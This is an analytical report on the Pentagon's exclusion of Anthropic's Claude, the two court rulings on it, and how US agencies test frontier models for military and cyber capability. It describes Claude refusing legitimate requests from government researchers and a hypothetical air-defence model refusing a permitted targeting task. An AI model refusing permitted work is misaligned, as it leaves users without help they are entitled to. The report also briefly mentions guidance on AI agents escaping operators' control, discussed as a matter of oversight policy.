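When Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on military use, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. A federal judge in California struck one down as unlawful retaliation, along with Trump's order. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems and contracts.

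### From negotiation to ultimatum

The fullest account is the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon's terms for using Claude had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

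Anthropic limited Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it considered the model too unreliable. It limited its use for surveillance because it thought Claude was capable of a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions to its limits, and this caused trouble later. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Michael cited this as proof that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role beyond the usage limits. Even if Anthropic meant the offer as a concession, an officer in the middle of an operation would be unlikely to welcome having to call a supplier.

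In January the Pentagon made "any lawful use" its standard contract language, and the dispute became public. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be calling Anthropic both a danger to military systems and indispensable to them.

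Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and his ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and anyone who did business with the military.

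Civilian agencies reacted within hours. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The formal justification came afterwards. On Monday 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the determinations. Anthropic received letters on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

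### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, out of concern that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and did so on 9 March.

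| | Older law (§ 3252) | 2018 act (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the system or product | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
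| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the older law, writing that the official reasons appeared to be "pretextual" (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could still buy it.

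### The California ruling

Lin had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. A company making this claim must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

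Much of the evidence of motive came from the government's own documents. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. In his memorandum, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The Pentagon had documented no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic during the two years its limits were already in force.

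The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that it would not have kept negotiating if Anthropic's speech had been the problem. Lin concluded that private negotiations were going fairly well while the government publicly punished Anthropic for its criticism. Michael's email undermines the claim that he feared sabotage, because someone who feared that would not want to sign a contract with the company. But the email is also consistent with a dispute about one contract term.

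The breadth of the ban is harder to explain as a contract dispute. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in defence, and Hegseth's ban covered business unrelated to the military. The government conceded in court that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose that ban.

Lin also held that the older law did not fit the facts. It concerns hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, it must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it.

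Michael repeated his warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon had also skipped mandatory steps. The law requires a reasoned finding that no less intrusive measure would work, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He argued that a reorganisation had given his office the job. Even so, the Pentagon had a conflict of interest, because the official judging how dangerous the supplier was also had an interest in winning a concession from it.

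Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit considered only the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that the word does not always imply a bad motive, and that the act concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. Anthropic had argued that the neighbouring words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited the definition to hostile acts.

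The majority relied on two episodes. In one, Claude refused requests from researchers at a government agency, almost certainly the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin's ruling describes a similar incident in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result.

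The other episode concerned an overseas military operation. Michael told the California court that an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in it. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The D.C. Circuit majority nevertheless saw a dispute about whether the contract allowed the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as expected.

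According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas concluded that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

These episodes are weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat, since one involved a civilian agency using a different version and the other ended with an assurance. But as Steptoe explains, the judges required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and they resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The refusals did show that training can stop a government user from doing legitimate work, and that the user may not find out until the model refuses.

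*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that the older law requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation harmed it, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. The courts also disagreed about whether urgency excused acting before Anthropic could respond. Lin saw no such urgency, while the majority pointed to the war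 with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her opinion she wrote that Congress intended the 2018 act for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. A contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

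### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected governments decide what armed forces may do, which is the principle behind its "any lawful use" clause. A company's executives answer to no voters, so a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has some power of command but none of the responsibility. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. After the September ruling, Michael welcomed the prospect that no company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

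A hypothetical air-defence unit uses a language model to sort radar tracks while missiles approach. The crew has two minutes, and the model refuses to rank the targets because the request resembles autonomous killing. Even if the refusal is a mistake and the contract plainly allows the task, the crew has no time to check the contract or contact the company. Testing beforehand would catch many such refusals but could not cover every way a tired operator might phrase a request.

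Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing, Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On this view, the Pentagon needs only to doubt that a system will do what a commander orders, even if it does not think Anthropic malicious.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and Lin agreed that it may choose its vendors. It is a weaker reason to exclude that supplier from other companies' contracts. The Pentagon argued that ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, whose model might be built into another company's software. That is a real problem, given how much Claude the military obtained through Palantir. However, Lin noted that Michael's memorandum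 did not mention it and that existing rules already appear to address risks from subcontractors.

The Pentagon has also accepted a similar risk from a competitor. OpenAI says its February agreement lets it run its own filters at its full discretion, and a filter can block a request at a bad moment as easily as a model's training can. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's filters might count as manipulation too. The main difference seems to be that the Pentagon agreed to them. A buyer is entitled to trust one supplier more than another, but the label then depends at least as much on the relationship as on the technology.

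### Anthropic's case

Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner". It had named in advance the two uses it would not allow, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. By this account, it was acting like any manufacturer that refuses to certify its product for a job it considers unsafe.

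One weakness in this position is that somebody must decide whether a particular operation counts as autonomous warfare or mass surveillance, and Anthropic and the Pentagon may disagree while the operation is under way. The exchange about the overseas operation ended harmlessly, but the Pentagon could reasonably ask what would have happened if Amodei had answered differently.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that the Pentagon bypassed the law's protections for notice and response, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

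Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives examples of how far the ruling might extend. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider might threaten to cut off a customer that doesn't pay. Each could deny the military something it needs, without hostile intent. These examples are probably too broad, since the majority relied on changes that Anthropic had made to its own product, and refusing to send staff doesn't change a product. The cloud provider is a closer match because it can switch off its own service.

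In October, 17 former national-security officials warned that such designations would undermine companies' safety commitments. They have some authority on this because people who have run security agencies have reason to want reliable tools. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former officials and a group of Catholic theologians also urged the court on 20 October to rehear the case. They claimed that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, whereas the Pentagon had treated that position as a threat to its operations.

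### The position in November 2026

A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the rehearing on 10 November, citing Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). According to Foretek, the government told the court on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Courts seldom grant rehearings, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this request has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

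The exclusion stands until the full court decides. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat it as in force and to find out where their work uses Anthropic's models. Its reach is still uncertain. Steptoe noted that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. Lin's permanent injunction against the wider ban also stands, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

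The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, the company met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model.

### Publishing a finding and acting on one

Anthropic showed that a developer can keep refusing the Pentagon, but it lost access to a large customer and spent most of a year in court. The full harm to the company is still unclear, partly because the injunction protected it from the broadest measures. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring proved it had suffered no stigma, but Lin gave this little weight because her order was already in force.

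The dispute was not about a measurement of military uplift. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude performs too poorly, whereas an uplift warning would be that a model helps an army too much. Its objection to surveillance was closer to a concern about uplift, because it involved something agencies could not do before. But Anthropic argued for that limit on the basis of law and technology and did not publish a test of how much Claude adds to an analyst's ability to track people.

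The rulings still suggest how American law might treat a developer that did publish such a test. Both courts regarded Anthropic's public statements as protected speech, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 act depends on what a supplier does to its product. A company that publishes an uncomfortable uplift figure while supplying the model on the agreed terms has done nothing to the product. But if it retrains the model to refuse the tested task, or demands a new limit in the contract, it is in much the same position as Anthropic.

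If the ruling stands, a developer may therefore have more legal protection for announcing a dangerous level of uplift than for doing something about it. That protection is uncertain, since Michael counted statements to the press as evidence of risk in his memorandum, and Anthropic needed more than five months to prove retaliation even with the officials' own posts as evidence.

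## Can a government test models that its own military buys?

A government can test models that its own military buys, and the United States does. The Commerce Department has evaluated frontier models more than 40 times, and since June 2026 the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has had the main say in deciding which models need special handling because of their hacking skills. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon and uses these models in its own work, so it may benefit more from some findings than from others. Nobody outside the government can check its tests.

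### The Commerce Department's programme

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

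The centre depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, making five in total, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Four of the five were also on the Pentagon's list of classified-network suppliers, published four days earlier, which included xAI as part of SpaceX. The fifth, Anthropic, was in court over its exclusion. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House publicly pressed it to do so.

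NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing procedure. A developer gives CAISI a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The developer may then improve the model, but NIST mentions no power to delay a release. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

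Government testers can get better access than most outside researchers. They can test a model with its refusals removed, which is probably closer than the public product to what a military customer might receive. In a classified setting, they can also use real intelligence about an adversary.

Other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members at its founding in November 2024, including the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, and two parts of the Pentagon, the NSA and the AI office, CDAO. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

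Members of the testing body help develop the tests and carry out joint risk assessments. One member, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), also awarded the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements, so the buyer belongs to the body that tests its suppliers' models.

### What the government tests for

Cyber, biological and chemical risks appear most often in the government's public documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that asks developers to monitor their models for these risks and to make sure the models do not break into computer systems by accident.

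TRAINS has a wider remit. Its founding announcement lists "conventional military capabilities" as a subject for research and testing, alongside nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security. The US government has therefore taken on, at least on paper, a kind of assessment that none of the four developers' safety frameworks requires.

No test results on conventional capability appear to be public. That is only weak evidence that nobody has run a test, because a finding about how much faster a model lets an army choose targets would almost certainly be classified. In the invented supply-planning example, the taskforce could bring together everything an assessor needs. The centre would have the model, and the Pentagon's members could provide the umpires and the software that staff already use.

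### The classified cyber benchmark

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the intelligence side of government a larger role. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

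The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department consults on the design of the process, but the order does not name it among those the director consults about a determination.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. It argues that giving the director both jobs, with no outside validation, weakens the framework's credibility because nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch errors.

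A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might be companies that run critical infrastructure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the window was reportedly 90 days in earlier drafts.

The order rules out any licensing or approval requirement, so a developer can decline to take part. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, thinks such voluntary arrangements tend to become expected, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. It also warns that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals-intelligence agency.

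The White House finished the framework for this access by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, the companies involved or the trusted partners. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI.

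The programme also leaves out open-weight models, which a foreign army could obtain most easily, so the classified benchmark will provide little evidence about the uplift an adversary could get without stealing or buying a model.

### The NSA as a customer

In late August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside government systems, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

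*NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted to acquire the best AI technology faster. The NSA was therefore looking for tools to adopt while helping to set up a testing programme for the companies that make them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that, three days after the executive order, Trump had also told the national-security agencies in NSPM-11 to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

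Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that the NSA was experimenting with one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The work on foreign networks comes close to an uplift assessment, but it could also be preparation for espionage or attack.

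The agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, which runs US military cyber operations. In written answers to the Senate before his confirmation, Rudd (2026) described four "equally important and interconnected" posts, which cover foreign signals intelligence, the security of the government's most sensitive systems, support for the armed services and military cyber operations. Rudd therefore decides whether a model's hacking skills are dangerous and also commands people who would like to use those skills.

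| Body | Part in testing | Interest in the models |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Evaluates models and chairs TRAINS | Main government contact for the AI industry |
| CDAO | Member of TRAINS | Awarded the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements |
| NSA | Member of TRAINS; its director identifies covered frontier models | Uses Mythos and wants access to all models |
| Energy Department laboratories | Ten were founding members of TRAINS | Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia use developers' models |
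| CISA | Member of TRAINS; the NSA's director consults its head | Defends civilian networks |

### How a finding could be bent

Suppose that a developer gives the NSA a new model 30 days before any trusted partner receives it. The agency finds that the model can break into a type of router used by both American hospitals and a foreign navy. The agency would then face choices that arise from its several roles.

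The testers work for a government that is also a customer. People who protect hospitals would treat a high score as a warning, while people who spy on navies would treat it as a reason to use the model. The agency has little reason to falsify the score, since both groups want to know what the model can do. It has more of a stake in what happens after the test.

Early access for testing could also give the government a head start in using new models. If a developer releases a major model every four months and offers each one for the full 30 days, the government has 90 days of early access a year. Five such developers would provide a combined 450 days, so with staggered dates the agency could hold at least one unreleased model all year. The order allows restrictions on "use", and a developer could insist that the agency only test its copy. The terms are unpublished, so nobody outside the programme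 knows whether they include such a limit.

The NSA may also gain when others cannot have the model, since the navy's hackers would find the same weakness if they had the same tool. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls, so one decision by the NSA's director could give the agency early access and help keep the model from foreigners. But restrictions can also hurt the agency, as when parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute over exporting Anthropic's models.

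The NSA must then decide whether to tell anyone what it found. If it tells the developer, the developer may train the model to refuse such requests or warn the router's manufacturer. That would make the hospitals safer, but the agency would lose a way into the navy's network. Governments already face this choice with ordinary software flaws. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

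Because the benchmarks are classified, nobody outside government can repeat them the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Wilson Sonsini also observes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set deadlines for replying to developers, and that developers have little ability to challenge a determination.

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. No agency had publicly confirmed this, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. The claim would be important if true, but the public does not know which systems were involved, what access the testers gave the model, or how long a skilled human team would have taken. Without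 that last figure as a baseline, the claim cannot be used to estimate uplift.

None of this shows that the NSA has bent a finding, only that it has a conflict of interest.

### What the public gets to see

The Commerce centre used to be the more open of the two testers, but it now publishes less regularly. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked officials to let the centre keep publishing where possible (Budd, 2026).

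Budd valued the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, and both evaluations he cited were of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In July the centre published an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. A government has a reason to publicise the weaknesses of a rival's models and keep quiet about those of its own suppliers. If it does so consistently, the public record could mislead even if every published result is accurate.

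By November the centre had stopped issuing its regular assessments, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. It had no permanent director, and former officials said that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to favour the technology industry. However, the centre did issue guidance with the NSA and CISA in autumn 2026 on what developers should do when AI agents escape their operators' control, ExecutiveGov reported.

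### Why the NSA might still be the right tester

The best argument for having the NSA test models is that it knows the baseline, meaning what skilled state hackers can already do. A university could test whether a model writes a working exploit, but could not tell whether the NSA or its Chinese counterpart has had a better one for years.

The NSA also has reasons to want accurate tests, because its analysts would depend on the model and its networks would be harmed if an adversary's model were better than expected. Both are strong reasons to let the agency run the tests, but they don't show that its director should decide which models exceed the threshold or what to disclose.

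Defence is a large part of the NSA's job. Its announcements on frontier models include a September advisory warning that China-based companies were copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs (NSA, 2026). The executive order also directs the agency to help set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the government wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible" (CyberScoop, 2026).

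Access has not always followed that priority. In April 2026, before the order, the NSA and the Commerce centre had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Anthropic was holding the model back and the White House was still negotiating access, so this may simply reflect which deals closed first.

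Another reply is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, not the Pentagon. It does not fight wars or collect intelligence, and its parent institute specialises in measurement. This separation is real, since neither CDAO nor the NSA could simply order the centre to change a result they disliked.

The centre is less separate from the Pentagon than an organisation chart suggests. It draws on Pentagon staff for expertise and answers to a commerce secretary who has made it industry's main point of contact. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it has also worked on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. That work is sensible, but it brings the centre closer to the buying side. The centre's budget is only $10 million a year, and under the executive order the NSA, which is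 part of the Pentagon, makes the decision about cyber capability. The Commerce Department's distance from the Pentagon therefore matters least in cyber, the field where the military most wants the models.

### Scale AI's double role

Governments can bring in outside testers, but those testers may also sell to the military. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, sells to the US military and helps CAISI build tests. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, the two developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses.

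Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. FedScoop reported that models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it had a possible harmful use. These results are unflattering to developers, which is mild evidence that Scale did not write the test to please them.

Scale's research lead said the aim was to measure how much uplift a novice gets from a model. The published scores measure how often the models are correct, but they do not show uplift because they include no results from unaided novices for comparison.

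Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outside chemists from checking whether the questions are sound.

Scale's conflict of interest is small because the government chose chemistry for the test. The Pentagon is not looking to buy a model that helps novices make poisons, so Scale has little to sell in that field. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said Scale could easily build such tests in "any domains" the government cares about. If the next test were in military planning, Scale could be helping to define good performance in a market where it hopes to sell. It would also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the government, which gives it both testing and military work.

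Private evaluators face a similar problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes potential conflicts of interest and a lopsided power dynamic between evaluators and the AI companies they assess. A company like Scale may have to satisfy developers, the testing agency and the military at once.

### The British comparison

The UK government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests frontier models and publishes results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written jointly with the American centre, appeared on 23 July, several weeks after the reported order to pause publication. It compares Kimi K3 with other models on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench and gives 95% confidence intervals.

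Outsiders can check a report like this because it names the benchmark and gives intervals that show how much of a difference could be due to chance. Since the weights of Kimi K3 are open, another laboratory could repeat the test. A developer that thought the comparison unfair could explain why in public. None of this is possible with the NSA's classified benchmark.

The UK institute has more money than CAISI, according to HeadTopics, which should make it less dependent on borrowed staff and equipment. Yet it is still part of a state whose armed forces and intelligence services want capable models. Kimi K3 is an easy case, because neither government has much reason to protect a Chinese developer. A harder case would be an unwelcome finding about a model that the UK had bought for its armed forces. Outsiders could check the finding if the institute published it, but otherwise they might never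 know that the test had taken place.

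## Should developers or states judge military uplift?

Measuring military uplift accurately takes both developers and states, because a developer knows better than anyone what its model can do and a state knows what its forces could do without the model. Whether a gain is acceptable is a political question. Elected legislators have the best claim to answer it, but only if they see the findings.

### Measuring and accepting

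Arguments over who should "judge" military AI tend to run together the jobs of measuring a gain and deciding whether to accept it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) similarly separates capability thresholds, which mark the abilities that make a model too dangerous, from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. It recommends that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because risk is harder to estimate. But it considers regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, so on this view companies can set them for now but have a weaker claim to do so.

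The two jobs are hard to separate completely. Suppose a legislature limits uplift in supply planning to three times, and testers measure 2.7 times, as in the invented example of the army staff. The model passes, but if the testers know that the true figure could be 20% higher, they should lower the threshold to 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5, and the model fails. Statistics can suggest how large this safety margin should be, but the choice also depends on whether it is worse to withhold a harmless tool or to release a dangerous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies often omit such margins.

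### The argument for states

The argument for states has three premises:

- The military value of a model depends on classified knowledge, such as what a force can already do.
- Only states hold that knowledge.
- Decisions about armed force belong to accountable governments.

The premises about knowledge are reasons to let states measure uplift, and the premise about accountability is a reason to let them decide what is acceptable.

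*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) argues that the US government should not depend wholly on companies' statements about their models, partly because its agencies have information about weapons threats that companies lack. But Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper of January 2025, warn against overestimating how much model testing needs a security clearance. Much of the testing for biological risk does not, because testers can ask how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory methods. Similarly, a tester needs no clearance to time staff officers planning the move of an imaginary brigade. The secret part is mostly the baseline, such as whether the army already has software that does the job.

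Knowledge of military uplift is not entirely confined to states, because some company employees have security clearances. But Thurnherr and colleagues think that developing tests on a large scale with classified material is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compares auditing regimes in other industries, such as finance, nuclear energy and defence contracting. In high-risk fields with sensitive information, government bodies or private auditors appointed by public authorities tend to do the audits.

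A state also has no evident reason to conclude that AI helps its own forces too much. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, quoted in Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who takes that seriously will look for gains that are too small or too unreliable. States sometimes limit their own weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missile defences in 1972, but usually in return for similar limits on a rival, which a state does not get by measuring its own gain.

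The premise about accountability has the widest support. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, points out that nobody would want the maker of the F-35 fighter to tell the Pentagon which missions the jet could fly. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a supplier could narrow an armed force's real choices less directly, through its policies, its updates or the withdrawal of its service. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), which is critical of Anthropic, argues that whether AI should pick bombing targets must not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

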